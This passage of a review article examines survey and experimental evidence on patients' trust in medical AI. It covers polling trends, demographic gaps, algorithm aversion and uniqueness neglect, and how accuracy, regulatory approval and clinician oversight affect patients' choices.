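The clearest sign of a decline comes from a national poll that Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) commissioned twice. The share of US adults who were open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% in May 2024 to 42% in January 2026. The share who believed that AI can make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Each poll covered about 1,000 people and had a margin of error of 3.5 points. The margin for the difference between the polls is therefore about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 10-point fall in openness. The Angus Reid figure for trust in healthcare AI fell similarly, from 52% in 2024 to 44% in 2026.

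Ravi Tripathi, the medical center's chief health informatics officer, attributes the drop to the usual hype cycle and expects openness to recover within two to five years, but the poll cannot test that explanation. The poll does show that patients' comfort with AI depends on the task. In the first round, 70% of respondents were comfortable with AI taking notes during an appointment, while only 52% were open to AI in their care, even though note-taking is itself a use of AI in care (Ohio State Wexner Medical Center, 2024).

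Another American comparison, *Trends in perception of generative AI in healthcare by US adult demographics* (Rader, Gertz and colleagues, 2026), found almost no overall change. It surveyed about 3,100 adults in May 2023 and again, with different people, in November 2025. Comfort with AI-led primary care fell by 1.0 percentage point, well within the margin of error. The share who thought AI was better than clinicians at diagnosis rose by 4.0 points.

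Average comfort with AI-led primary care stayed flat, but it fell by 9.0 points among Democrats and rose by 5.3 among Republicans. Republicans were less favourable than Democrats in 2023 and more favourable by 2025. Rader and colleagues recruited people who had just finished an unrelated online survey, a less representative method than Ohio State's. Unlike Ohio State, they asked about care led by AI, and they started a year earlier. If openness rose during 2023 and fell after 2024, both results could be right. Pew did not repeat either question in its 2026 poll, so that poll cannot resolve the difference.

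*Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the same 5,899 people in Denmark in 2022 and 2024. The share who thought the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks fell from 40% to 35%, while the share who thought the reverse rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. Because the same people answered both times, these shifts were not caused by a change in who responded. In 2024, the largest group, 39%, did not know. The participants were 65 years old on average and about half had diabetes, so younger Danes' views may have changed differently.

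*Changes in the acceptance of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Suzuki, Tamori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear change in Japan over a longer period. The researchers asked members of the public whether they would be willing to use medical AI, defined as AI that decides on diagnosis and treatment without a physician. The average answer was 3.23 out of 5 in 2018 and 3.35 in 2025, a difference that could be due to chance. The American decline since 2024 is probably real for the question Ohio State asked, but the evidence does not show that trust has collapsed in general, or that it has clearly grown as AI has become more familiar.

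### Who trusts less

Women trust AI somewhat less than men in most of these surveys. Among the hospital patients, 45.0% of women and 51.4% of men were confident that AI can improve health care. Nong and Platt report an odds ratio of 0.77 for women's trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. This means that women's odds of having that trust (the share who have it divided by the share who do not) were 0.77 times those of otherwise similar men. If 37% of men had that trust, about 31% of similar women would, a gap of roughly six points, as among the hospital patients.

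The San Francisco survey and a British one on diabetic eye screening, *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes*, also found women less positive than men. But the gap does not appear on every question. Nong and Platt found no difference between women and men in trust that the health system would protect them from harm by AI. Carmona Clavijo and colleagues found women less comfortable with the chatbot but, after adjusting for other factors, not with the doctor's tool.

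Trust in the health system makes a larger difference. People with high general trust in it had 4.29 times the odds of trusting it to use AI responsibly. If the high-trust and low-trust groups were equally large, about half of the high-trust group and a fifth of the low-trust group would trust it to do so. Carmona Clavijo and colleagues likewise found that people who feel respected when they seek care are more comfortable with the doctor's tool. The Riyadh finding that patients closer to their doctors trust AI slightly less doesn't contradict this, because it concerned patients' own doctors and not the health system.

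People who had experienced discrimination in health care were less likely to trust how AI would be used in their care. Nong and Platt found an odds ratio of 0.66 for trust in responsible use, which corresponds to a drop from 36% to about 27%, and 0.57 for trust in protection from harm. Both results come from a single survey.

Almost everywhere, people who are more familiar with AI also trust it more, but familiarity may not be the cause. Among the hospital patients, 77.3% of self-described AI experts were confident that AI can improve health care, compared with 35.9% of those who had never heard of AI. In San Francisco, awareness of AI predicted people's views of its benefits better than sex, age or race did. But Nong and Platt tested people's knowledge with a true-or-false question, instead of asking them to rate it themselves, and found no association between knowledge and trust.

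The Danish study suggests that people who already like AI are more likely to try it. By 2024, a fifth of its participants had tried ChatGPT. Of these, 62% had already seen mainly benefits in AI in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, compared with 35% of the others. Among participants who were unsure about AI in 2022, 29% of those who went on to try ChatGPT came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of those who did not. Isaksen and colleagues conclude that exposure could help to counter scepticism. But trying ChatGPT did not prevent an overall decline. Over the two years, the share who saw mainly benefits fell by 5.8 percentage points in both groups, before any statistical adjustment. The American trend also fits, since comfort with AI-led care stayed flat while the share of adults who had heard "a lot" about generative AI rose from 26.5% to 42.9%.

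In the multinational survey, 56% of patients in very poor health had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7% of those in very good health. The researchers suggest that depression or earlier misdiagnoses may make sicker patients more sceptical. If the gap is real, it matters because sicker patients are the most likely to encounter medical AI. But only 203 of the 13,806 patients described their health as very poor, and no other survey cited here found a comparable gap. In Denmark, having diabetes made little difference to people's views.

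Findings on age conflict. Older people trusted AI much less in Riyadh, but the multinational survey found no clear association between age and general attitudes, and Nong and Platt found none between age and trust. In the United States, comfort with AI-led primary care fell by 8.4 points among adults under 35 between 2023 and 2025. Wewetzer and colleagues found that trust in AI diagnosis was 0.25 points lower on the six-point scale in rural areas than in the city of Kiel. That difference is small and comes from one German state, but rural patients like Ruth, who have no specialist nearby, could gain the most from such screening.

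Racial differences in trust vary by country and by question. Asian Americans' odds of trusting their health system to use AI responsibly were 2.64 times those of White Americans, but Nong and Platt's sample included only 53 Asian Americans. In the British eye-screening survey, Asian and Black respondents were both less positive than White respondents. Nong and Platt did not find lower trust among Black Americans, but Carmona Clavijo and colleagues found that Black respondents' odds of being comfortable with the doctor's AI tool were about half those of White respondents. Black respondents were no less comfortable with the chatbot. If that pattern holds up, their reservations may have more to do with the clinic than with the software.

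## Why do some people resist medical AI that performs well?

Some patients hesitate to use medical AI because they doubt that it works, and good results might persuade them. Others hesitate even after reading that the software does as well as a doctor, which is harder to explain. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, but they define the term differently. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers use it for any basic disapproval of algorithms, while others reserve it for people who reject an algorithm that is recognisably the best option. A patient who turns down untested software fits the broad definition but may just be cautious.

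The term comes from forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, described in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. Participants with money at stake chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even in a task where the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm. Ruth has never seen the retinal software fail, though, so any reluctance she feels must have another cause.

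### Fear of being treated as average

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that patients resist medical AI because they see their bodies and circumstances as unusual and expect software to treat everyone alike, whereas a doctor would notice what makes them different. They call this uniqueness neglect. If this is right, patients should be less reluctant when the software takes account of the individual, even if it becomes no more accurate.

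The team ran a series of experiments on stress, skin cancer, emergency triage and heart surgery. In one, 26% of people signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40% for one by a human (cited in Esmaeilzadeh, Mirzaei and Dharanikota, 2021, *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*). In several of the others, participants read that the AI and the human were equally accurate, so doubts about accuracy should not explain their preference for the human. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised or when a human oversaw its decisions. The result for personalised care is the better evidence for uniqueness neglect, because an overseeing doctor also brings human contact and someone to blame.

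Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed three of the experiments. Participants had chosen between two providers on a 7-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the second provider. When a human and an AI were equally accurate, people leaned towards the human. When the AI was more accurate, people preferred it, with average answers between 4.64 and 5.97, but less strongly than they preferred a more accurate human doctor.

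In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni and colleagues agreed that accuracy and price can outweigh the dislike of AI, and said they had never claimed otherwise. In their conjoint experiment, whether the provider was human or AI affected participants' choices slightly more than accuracy did. But accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%, and it might have mattered more than the type of provider if the range had been wider. In the rash experiment by Bracic and colleagues, above-specialist accuracy mattered more to participants than a clinician's presence.

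Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) warned that researchers would cite the 2019 work as if accuracy could not overcome people's dislike of AI. In 2021, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote that most people in this research preferred a human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* reports a similar preference among surgical patients, who favoured a doctor with poorer information over a chatbot with better information. However, its text and figure label the two options in opposite ways, so the direction of that result is uncertain.

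Later tests give mixed support for uniqueness neglect. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* (Frank, Elbæk and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people in Denmark and France during the first wave of COVID-19. Only about one in ten would have chosen an AI over a physician to diagnose them. Yet respondents worried almost equally that an AI or a physician would overlook what was unique about their condition. In France, the average worry was 0.70 for the AI and 0.69 for the physician on a scale from 0 to 1.

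People had 44% higher odds of choosing the AI for each standard deviation increase in worry about being overlooked by a physician. Worry about being overlooked by the AI did not clearly predict their choices. That second result is not a clear failure to replicate, because the analysis held trust in AI constant. If people who expect the AI to overlook them trust it less, and avoid it for that reason, the analysis would hide most of the effect. Frank and colleagues themselves think the worry probably comes before trust.

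*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, an American experiment, gives more support to the theory that patients resist AI because they think it neglects their individuality. Of the respondents, 52.9% chose a human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. Some had read that the AI clinic's staff would interview them for 45 minutes and listen carefully to their values and goals. This raised the odds of choosing the AI clinic by 27%, equivalent to a rise in the share choosing it from about 44% to 50%. But patients may want 45 minutes of someone's attention whether or not they think AI neglects their individuality.

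### Doctors are opaque too

Patients often call AI a black box because they cannot see how it reaches a decision. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) argues that resistance also comes from people wrongly believing that they understand how doctors decide, which makes AI seem more mysterious by comparison than it should.

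Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* (2020) describes a test in which participants rated how well they understood the way a dermatologist, or an algorithm, finds cancer in skin scans. They then wrote out how they thought it was done and rated their understanding again. According to a poster by Cadario (2020), average ratings on a 7-point scale fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm. In trying to explain, people noticed that they understood the doctor's method less well than they had thought. The gap between doctor and algorithm shrank by just over a third, so this illusion accounts for at most part of it.

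The team then tried to close the gap by improving people's understanding of the algorithm, using a diagram that showed how it compares a mole with a library of harmless and cancerous ones. People shown a diagram of how the doctor or the algorithm works rated the two as almost equally understandable. The preference for the doctor fell from 0.57 points to 0.01 in one experiment and from 1.08 to 0.58 in another. Better understanding therefore made people more willing to use the algorithm, but some still preferred a doctor for other reasons. The published paper covers five such experiments with 2,699 people.

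It also includes a field test of two Google search advertisements for a skin cancer app, which appeared 14,013 times in total. People clicked on the plain version 3.29% of the time, and on the version explaining that the app compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles 6.36% of the time. Clicking is real behaviour, but people who click may not go on to use the app or believe its result.

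Explanations are a risky way to raise trust because they can also make wrong answers convincing. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment published in August 2026 in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to doctors, used an AI tool for skin conditions. The tool's written explanations raised the public's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The mole diagram has a similar weakness, since it shows how the app works but not how often the app is right.

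It can be reasonable to trust a doctor whose reasoning one cannot follow. According to an article from the British Psychological Society, experts such as judges have come through long, competitive careers, which suggests that their methods are sound, whatever those methods are. A solid track record could do the same for an algorithm, but that may not be enough for some people. In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 3,030 people in Germany about imaginary hospital AI systems that varied independently in reliability, transparency, cost and autonomy. Reliability mattered most, but people also strongly disapproved of systems whose decisions nobody could trace.

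### Someone to share the responsibility

Patients may resist a program's advice because following it feels more like making the decision themselves. If a doctor recommends an operation and it goes badly, the patient can tell herself that she followed medical advice. In *Do patients trust computers?*, Promberger and Baron (2006) tested this idea using medical scenarios with a recommendation for or against an operation. Participants were more likely to follow the recommendation when it came from a physician than from a computer program.

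They also said they would feel less responsible following a recommendation than going against it, and the physician's advice relieved them of more responsibility than the program's did. This difference partly explained why they followed the physician more. In another experiment, people wanted more of a say in the decision when a computer made the recommendation. They also trusted the physician more to recommend well, so responsibility was only one of their reasons.

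Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues found something similar with AI. They presented 634 Americans with scenarios about an acute or a chronic illness, in which the patient saw a doctor, a doctor using AI, or only the AI. People's concerns about liability, privacy, communication and regulation differed between the scenarios, but their concern about errors did not differ significantly. This suggests that accuracy was not their main worry when AI took over part of the doctor's role, though it doesn't prove that they thought the AI was as safe as the doctor.

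### When people prefer the algorithm

People sometimes prefer algorithmic advice, a preference researchers call algorithm appreciation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, and proposed that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human and whether the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and the task did not need personalising (Cohen's d = 0.27). In all other cases, they preferred humans (d = 0.50).

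The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates results by how capable the AI seemed and whether the task needed a personal approach. When the AI seemed more capable but the task needed a personal approach, people still preferred humans, with an effect size of 0.43 after eight outliers were removed. This supports Longoni and colleagues' explanation, uniqueness neglect, since capability alone did not make people prefer the AI. But uniqueness neglect can't explain why the preference for humans was about as strong, at 0.47, when the AI seemed less capable and the task needed no personalising. The pooled studies also cover tasks ranging from hiring to news writing. They include the original experiments on uniqueness, understanding and responsibility, so the meta-analysis is not an independent test of those findings.

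Resistance may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of two decades of consumer experiments, found an average aversion to AI of d = 0.21, but close to zero in the most recent years. Effects were also smaller in more realistic studies, so the experiments of 2006 and 2019 may overstate how much people resist AI now. Neither review is specific to medicine, and their findings on robots conflict. One found the most negative reactions to AI with a body, while the other found stronger appreciation for robots than for software.

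Within medicine, preferences depend on the task, much as the two-question theory predicts. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management*, half of patients preferred AI for collecting and tracking their data, while 48% preferred a health professional for personal reflection and 35% preferred one for treatment decisions. As in the Riyadh survey, patients who had a better relationship with their health professionals were less inclined towards AI, in this case for treatment decisions. People may also like what AI writes without wanting it in charge of their care. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that evaluators often favoured the AI's answer over a physician's, and in one study they chose it 78.6% of the time.

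People's resistance to medical AI may depend on their feelings as well as their beliefs about the AI. *Feeling powerful and less emotional* reports experiments in which researchers made some people feel more powerful. Those people were less averse to medical AI, although the AI was the same.

### A nurse, an AI nurse and ChatGPT

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) compared the effects of who gives advice and what the advice says. In July 2025 they told 1,502 US adults that the advice they were about to read came from one of three randomly assigned sources: a licensed nurse on a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Everyone in the final sample had correctly identified the source when asked.

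Each participant read three conversations. In one, a patient trying to lower their cholesterol asked about eating eggs. In another, a patient with chest discomfort asked whether to go to the emergency room. For these two, the researchers also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. The intuitive advice for the cholesterol patient was to cut saturated fat, while the counterintuitive advice was to cut carbohydrates and allowed full-fat dairy. For the patient with chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care, while the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. All the advice was meant to be accurate.

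People rated the human nurse's advice as more credible (3.53 out of 5) than the AI nurse's (3.13) or ChatGPT's (3.21). The AI nurse's supposed medical training gave it no overall advantage over ChatGPT. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between human and AI. When participants said whether the patient should take the advice, intuitiveness mattered more than the source. On a 4-point scale, intuitive advice scored 0.28 higher than counterintuitive advice, while the human nurse scored 0.16 higher than the AI nurse and 0.14 higher than ChatGPT.

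Counterintuitive advice lost more credibility when the stakes were high. It scored 0.48 points lower than intuitive advice for chest pain, but only 0.20 points lower for cholesterol. This was true whoever gave the advice, so people were not holding AI to a special standard. Their caution about chest pain seems sensible. An unnecessary hospital trip takes an evening and may lead to a large bill, but staying at home with a heart attack can be fatal, and someone told not to worry cannot check whether that advice is right.

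The remaining conversation was about egg freezing. The advice was neutral, leaned conservative by stressing natural conception and starting a family, or leaned liberal by stressing a woman's autonomy. People found the conservative version least credible, rating it 3.06 compared with 3.42 for the neutral one. They did not see AI as less politically biased than the nurse, although Landrum and colleagues had expected them to.

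Participants then rated the source itself on 7-point scales. The human nurse scored 5.6 for competence, the AI nurse 4.82 and ChatGPT 4.88, and benevolence ratings followed a similar pattern. All three sources scored above the midpoint, so participants found the AI less credible than the nurse but did not dismiss it. Those with more experience of generative AI rated all three sources higher.

Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do." More sceptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent (correlation 0.18) and the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13). They also tended to rate the human nurse as less competent, but that correlation (−0.08) could be due to chance. Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse appeals to sceptics because it seems expert but is not part of the medical establishment.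 ChatGPT is not part of it either, yet sceptics did not rate it more highly, perhaps because it has no medical role.

These correlations are small, with scepticism accounting for about 3% of the variation in the AI nurse's competence ratings, and the analysis was exploratory. But the result agrees with Frank and colleagues' survey, in which people who distrusted physicians were more likely to choose AI. Both findings suggest that some patients are attracted to AI because it is not a doctor.

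### What patients say in interviews

In interviews, patients can bring up causes of resistance that researchers didn't think to test in experiments. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 interview and focus-group studies. Their 528 participants included the Norwegian men with prostate cancer.

Many patients feared losing control of their data. They thought anything uploaded would stay online permanently or be used commercially, and they wanted to be told before it was shared. They also doubted that AI could allow for each person's circumstances, which supports the idea of uniqueness neglect with evidence from outside the laboratory. One said the accuracy would be "kind of iffy" because everybody has their own risk factors. Others had found serious mistakes in their medical records and worried about software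 trained on such records. A Norwegian participant asked who would correct the AI if it "learns wrong".

Patients raised accountability as often as privacy. They did not know whether the developer, the hospital or the doctor would be responsible for an error, and some wanted the right to correct false assumptions about themselves. Patients also feared that doctors would look at the software and listen to them less. As in the Norwegian study, many would accept AI if their own medical team vouched for it.

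A British study of an AI translation and symptom-checking tool included seven Bangladeshi patients. Despite fears that poorer patients would be left behind, the tool gave patients a private way to raise embarrassing problems and avoid staff they saw as biased gatekeepers. Like the American sceptics, these patients had a reason to prefer an alternative to the usual human contact.

Hou and colleagues have high confidence in most of these themes and moderate confidence in the one on ethics and equity. These ratings mean that the concerns are real and recur across studies, but the ratings do not measure how many patients share them. The review looked specifically for concerns, so its findings do not show how those concerns compare with patients' hopes.

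### Bias or missing information

Better performance would ease patients' fear of error if they learned about it and believed it. It would only partly ease their fear of being an exception, because software that is more accurate on average can still do poorly for some people. Suppose the retinal software is right for 920 of 1,000 patients and a doctor is right for 880. Of those patients, 100 have cataracts that blur the photograph, and the software is right for only 70 of them, while the doctor is right for 88. If Ruth has a cataract, she is better off with the doctor, even though the software is more accurate overall.

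Greater accuracy would do even less to address concerns about privacy, accountability and contact with doctors. Ruth could still refuse to let the vendor keep her photographs. With fewer errors, the question of who is responsible would come up less often, but patients who were harmed would still need an answer. Clinics could even use greater accuracy as a reason to shorten appointments, which would reduce contact. These objections call for rules on data, clear liability and time with a doctor. *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* found that patients were reluctant to use AI even when they knew it was as accurate as an expert, and linked this partly to worries about privacy.

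Resistance is a bias when a patient holds software to a standard she would not apply to a doctor, or keeps a belief despite good evidence against it. Dietvorst's participants applied a double standard when they abandoned an algorithm for its errors and relied on people who made more errors. So does a patient who rejects software as a black box while wrongly assuming that she could explain how her dermatologist decides. Ruth would also be biased if the clinic showed her that the software does better than doctors on patients with cataracts too, and she still insisted that it could not handle her eyes. If she accepted the figures but wanted a doctor who would answer for mistakes, her choice would reflect what she values in her care rather than a bias.

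Outside experiments, patients rarely see figures on how well a medical AI performs. A patient who has no results for people like her, and does not know who is liable or where her data goes, has good reason to hesitate. Preference for AI can also be biased. In a study by Landrum and colleagues, the human nurse and the AI nurse offered the same advice, so the sceptics who thought more highly of the AI nurse had no better evidence than the people who preferred the human.

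## How much do accuracy, approval and a doctor's presence raise trust?

In a conjoint experiment, Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary clinic visits for a rash, to measure how much accuracy, approval and a clinician's presence each affected their choices. In the scenario, respondents had searched online and suspected dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At the clinic, a staff member sent them to a booth that photographed the rash, and an AI model gave an initial diagnosis. The visits all cost the same but differed in how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, who had approved the AI and what data its developers had trained it on.

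Each average marginal component effect is a difference in how often respondents chose a visit. Accuracy had four levels, each appearing in about a quarter of the visits. The published effects imply that respondents chose about 31% of visits where the AI was less accurate than a general practitioner (GP), 50% where it matched a GP, 56% where it matched a specialist and 63% where it beat a specialist. Each level's effect is its difference from the lowest level, so better-than-specialist accuracy adds 32.5 percentage points.

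| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Added chance of being chosen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a GP | 32.5 | 31.0 to 33.9 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a GP | 24.8 | 23.4 to 26.2 |
| AI as good as a GP | AI worse than a GP | 19.1 | 17.7 to 20.5 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 | 17.3 to 19.5 |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | 11.9 | 10.6 to 13.1 |
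| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo certification | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | 7.8 | 6.8 to 8.8 |
| Mostly white, male and wealthy training data | No information about the data | No significant difference | |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most. This is true over the full range they tested, but that range starts with AI that is worse than a GP, which few clinics would knowingly use. More than half of the accuracy effect comes from raising the AI to a GP's standard. Improving it from there to better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence does. A clinic choosing between two decent systems might therefore please patients more by having a clinician in the room than by buying the better system.

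Trust ratings followed almost the same pattern as choices, except that GP-level accuracy raised trust more than a clinician's presence did. The two had about the same effect on which visit people chose. Women trusted the visits less than men did overall, but the same features influenced both groups.

People gave the least weight to certification by the local hospital, though it is the only one of the three kinds of approval that can show that a system works on a particular clinic's patients and equipment. The Mayo Clinic, a famous American hospital group, stood in for the national testing laboratories that some experts have proposed. Its 11.1 points may partly reflect its name, and an unfamiliar laboratory might add fewer.

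Respondents favored representative training data, so they must have read the description of the data. Oddly, they treated data drawn mostly from wealthy white men no differently from data they knew nothing about, perhaps because they assumed the worst when they had no information. A developer who disclosed skewed data was therefore no worse off than one who said nothing. The makeup of the data matters for diagnosing a rash because the accuracy of AI skin diagnosis can vary with skin tone.

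### Adding up the effects

A visit with a clinician present and AI as good as a GP scores slightly higher than a visit with no clinician and AI that beats a specialist, at 37.5 points (19.1 + 18.4) versus 32.5. If the other features vary at random, these scores imply that people would choose the first visit in about 59% of its pairings with all the other visits in the experiment, and the second in about 54%. These percentages don't show how often people would choose one of these two visits over the other.

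The sum is only an approximation, because each effect is an average over all the other features. The 18.4 points for a clinician are an average across AI of every quality, from poor to excellent. A clinician's value may well vary with that quality, since poor AI leaves more mistakes to catch. If a clinician added 36 points to AI that is worse than a GP, 14 to AI at GP or specialist level, and 10 to AI that beats a specialist, the average would still be about 18.4. But the order of the two clinics would reverse, with the excellent AI on its own leading by about a point.

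Approvals raise the same problem. The separate effects of the three kinds sum to 30 points, nearly as much as the effect of better-than-specialist accuracy, but a patient who already knows that the FDA has approved a system may not trust it much more after learning of a second or third approval. Bracic and colleagues say that their design cannot evaluate such combinations.

Participants in the experiment were also told how accurate the AI was for every visit. FDA approval therefore added 11.1 points among people who already knew the AI's accuracy. Real patients usually don't know it, and may treat approval as the best available sign of accuracy.

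### Approval, accuracy and oversight on a label

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested how patients respond to this information on a label like those on food packaging. They asked 340 US patients to imagine that their own clinician had recommended a smartwatch app that uses AI to spot atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. Each participant compared 16 pairs of labels and said, for each pair, which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

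Mentioning regulatory approval raised the chance that people would trust a device by 19.3 percentage points. High rather than low accuracy raised it by 16.6 points, a statement that a clinician verifies the results by 15.5, and an explanation of what the AI adds to ordinary care by 14.1. For willingness to use the device, clinician oversight had the largest effect of the four, at 17.9 points, and approval the smallest, at 13.3. The margins of error overlap for most of these figures, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But approval seems to matter more for trust than for willingness to use the device, perhaps because a user needs someone to call when the device sounds an alert.

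Approval appears to have a stronger effect here than in the rash experiment, but the two figures are not comparable. Effects in a choice experiment depend on what else varies, and these labels had two levels of accuracy instead of four and no competing certificates. In both experiments, accuracy, approval and a clinician's presence all mattered, and none made the others irrelevant.

Some information had little effect on trust. Being told that the device had been tested on outside patients, and not only on the developer's own, raised trust by 2.8 points. A promise to look for faults proactively, instead of fixing them after they appear, had no measurable effect. An expert could arguably learn more from either of these than from an endorsement about whether a device deserves trust, but a layperson may not see why they matter. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the wording may have reassured people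 that the basics were in place.

The effects of labels also differed between groups. Among people who were good at reading health information, approval raised willingness to use the device by 19.9 points and high accuracy raised it by 21.4. Among people who were worse at it, the gains were 5.8 and 7.7. Clinician oversight mattered most to people aged 55 or over, whose willingness rose by 30.1 points, compared with 13 to 14 in younger groups. Labels might therefore have the least effect on patients who struggle with written information. Even these figures come from an unusually educated sample, in which 78% had at least a bachelor's degree.

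In another part of the study, participants rated labels one at a time, which is closer to how patients encounter real devices. When the label showed high accuracy, participants had 1.48 times the odds of giving a higher rating for trust in the device's results. Oversight and approval had no clear effect on that rating, though both raised people's intention to use the device. The analysis may understate the effect of oversight and approval on trust, because it controlled for how credible people found the label, and both had made the label more credible.

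Approval (odds ratio 0.63) and oversight (0.75) also made people less inclined to seek a second opinion. High accuracy had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. That is a little worrying, because accuracy is the best reason to skip a second opinion. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, an interview study of similar labels, one participant thought a label could save people time and money by helping them decide whether they needed to consult their clinician at all.

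### A doctor who explains, or a doctor who decides

An older experiment seems to contradict the finding that patients want a doctor involved. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, researchers asked 2,675 Americans in early 2021 to choose between a specialist and an AI clinic for suspected leukaemia or sleep apnoea. In some versions, their regular doctor told them that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists, which raised the odds of choosing the AI clinic by 48%, equivalent to an increase from about 42% to 52% in the share choosing it. When the doctor said that he recommended the AI clinic to all his patients and the nurse had already found appointments there, the odds rose by 25%, or about six percentage points.

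The regular doctor's promise to explain the results and work them into his own opinion, instead of leaving the patient to read them on the portal, did not lead more people to choose the AI. The researchers called this their most surprising result. The wording may explain it, because the doctor promised to explain results "from either clinic", which made both options more attractive and gave nobody a reason to switch to the AI. The promise also left the diagnosis entirely to the machine, since the doctor would explain the result but not check it.

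The effect of accuracy is also hard to interpret because the patient's own doctor was the one who described it. Some respondents may have been persuaded by the evidence and others by the doctor's endorsement. In interviews before the experiment, most of the 24 patients, from clinics in Tucson, Arizona, chose an oncologist over an AI laboratory even though they had read that the laboratory was more accurate.

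In *Compliance with medical recommendations depending on the use of artificial intelligence*, Soellner and Koenigstorfer (2021) asked 452 Americans to imagine a skin cancer diagnosis from a physician, a physician using AI, or AI alone. Everyone received the same treatment recommendation, creams and tablets, and rated how likely they were to follow it. Compared with AI alone, intentions on a 7-point scale were 0.47 points higher with the physician and 0.49 points higher with the physician using AI, so the physician's use of AI did not lower intentions.

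Soellner and Koenigstorfer also measured two possible reasons: social presence, the sense that a real, warm person is involved, and how innovative the process seemed. A physician scored almost two points higher on social presence than AI alone, but a physician without AI seemed less innovative. A physician with AI seemed as warm as a physician alone and as innovative as AI alone. People who reported more social presence or innovativeness were more willing to follow the advice. The researchers did not vary either quality independently, so some other difference between the scenarios may explain the link.

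If warmth is part of what a physician adds, patients may value physicians for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. But a physician using AI had an advantage over AI alone only when the cancer was at an early stage, not when it was more advanced, which is when one might expect patients to want a doctor most. That result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Another experiment, *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, instead found that people said they would be most likely to follow treatment from a human doctor, less likely with a doctor using AI, and least likely with AI alone. Each person rated all three options, which may have encouraged them to rank them, whereas participants in Soellner and Koenigstorfer's study saw only one.

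How a doctor uses the AI may affect trust more than whether a doctor is involved at all. In their second eye-clinic experiment, with 570 people, Schaffernak and colleagues also varied when the doctor saw the AI's suggested diagnosis. People trusted the decision less when the doctor looked at the retinal images and the suggestion at the same time than when the AI had only highlighted features of the image. This difference disappeared when the doctor examined the images alone before seeing the suggestion. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion could sway the doctor. They seem to want the doctor to form an opinion before the software can influence it, which fits LaRosa and Danks's distinction between intelligent users and button-pushers.

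### When the doctor and the AI disagree

A doctor who always agrees with the software adds little protection, so oversight depends on patients accepting that the doctor will sometimes overrule it. Most patients accepted this when asked in general terms in *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, a 2021 survey of 229 patients at one centre. If the doctor and the AI disagreed, 66.8% said the doctor's diagnosis should count and 2.6% chose the AI's, while most of the rest were undecided.

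A specific case gives a different picture. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), asked 1,606 US adults to imagine a scan to screen for lung cancer. The scan showed a small lump, or nodule. A reading of 7 millimetres meant a 1% to 2% risk of cancer and another scan in six months. A reading of 9 millimetres meant a risk of 5% to 15% and more imaging at once. Participants received one of four reports at random and then chose between waiting and an immediate scan:

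- When a radiologist alone advised waiting, 63.0% followed the advice.
- When the radiologist and the AI both advised waiting, 63.3% followed it.
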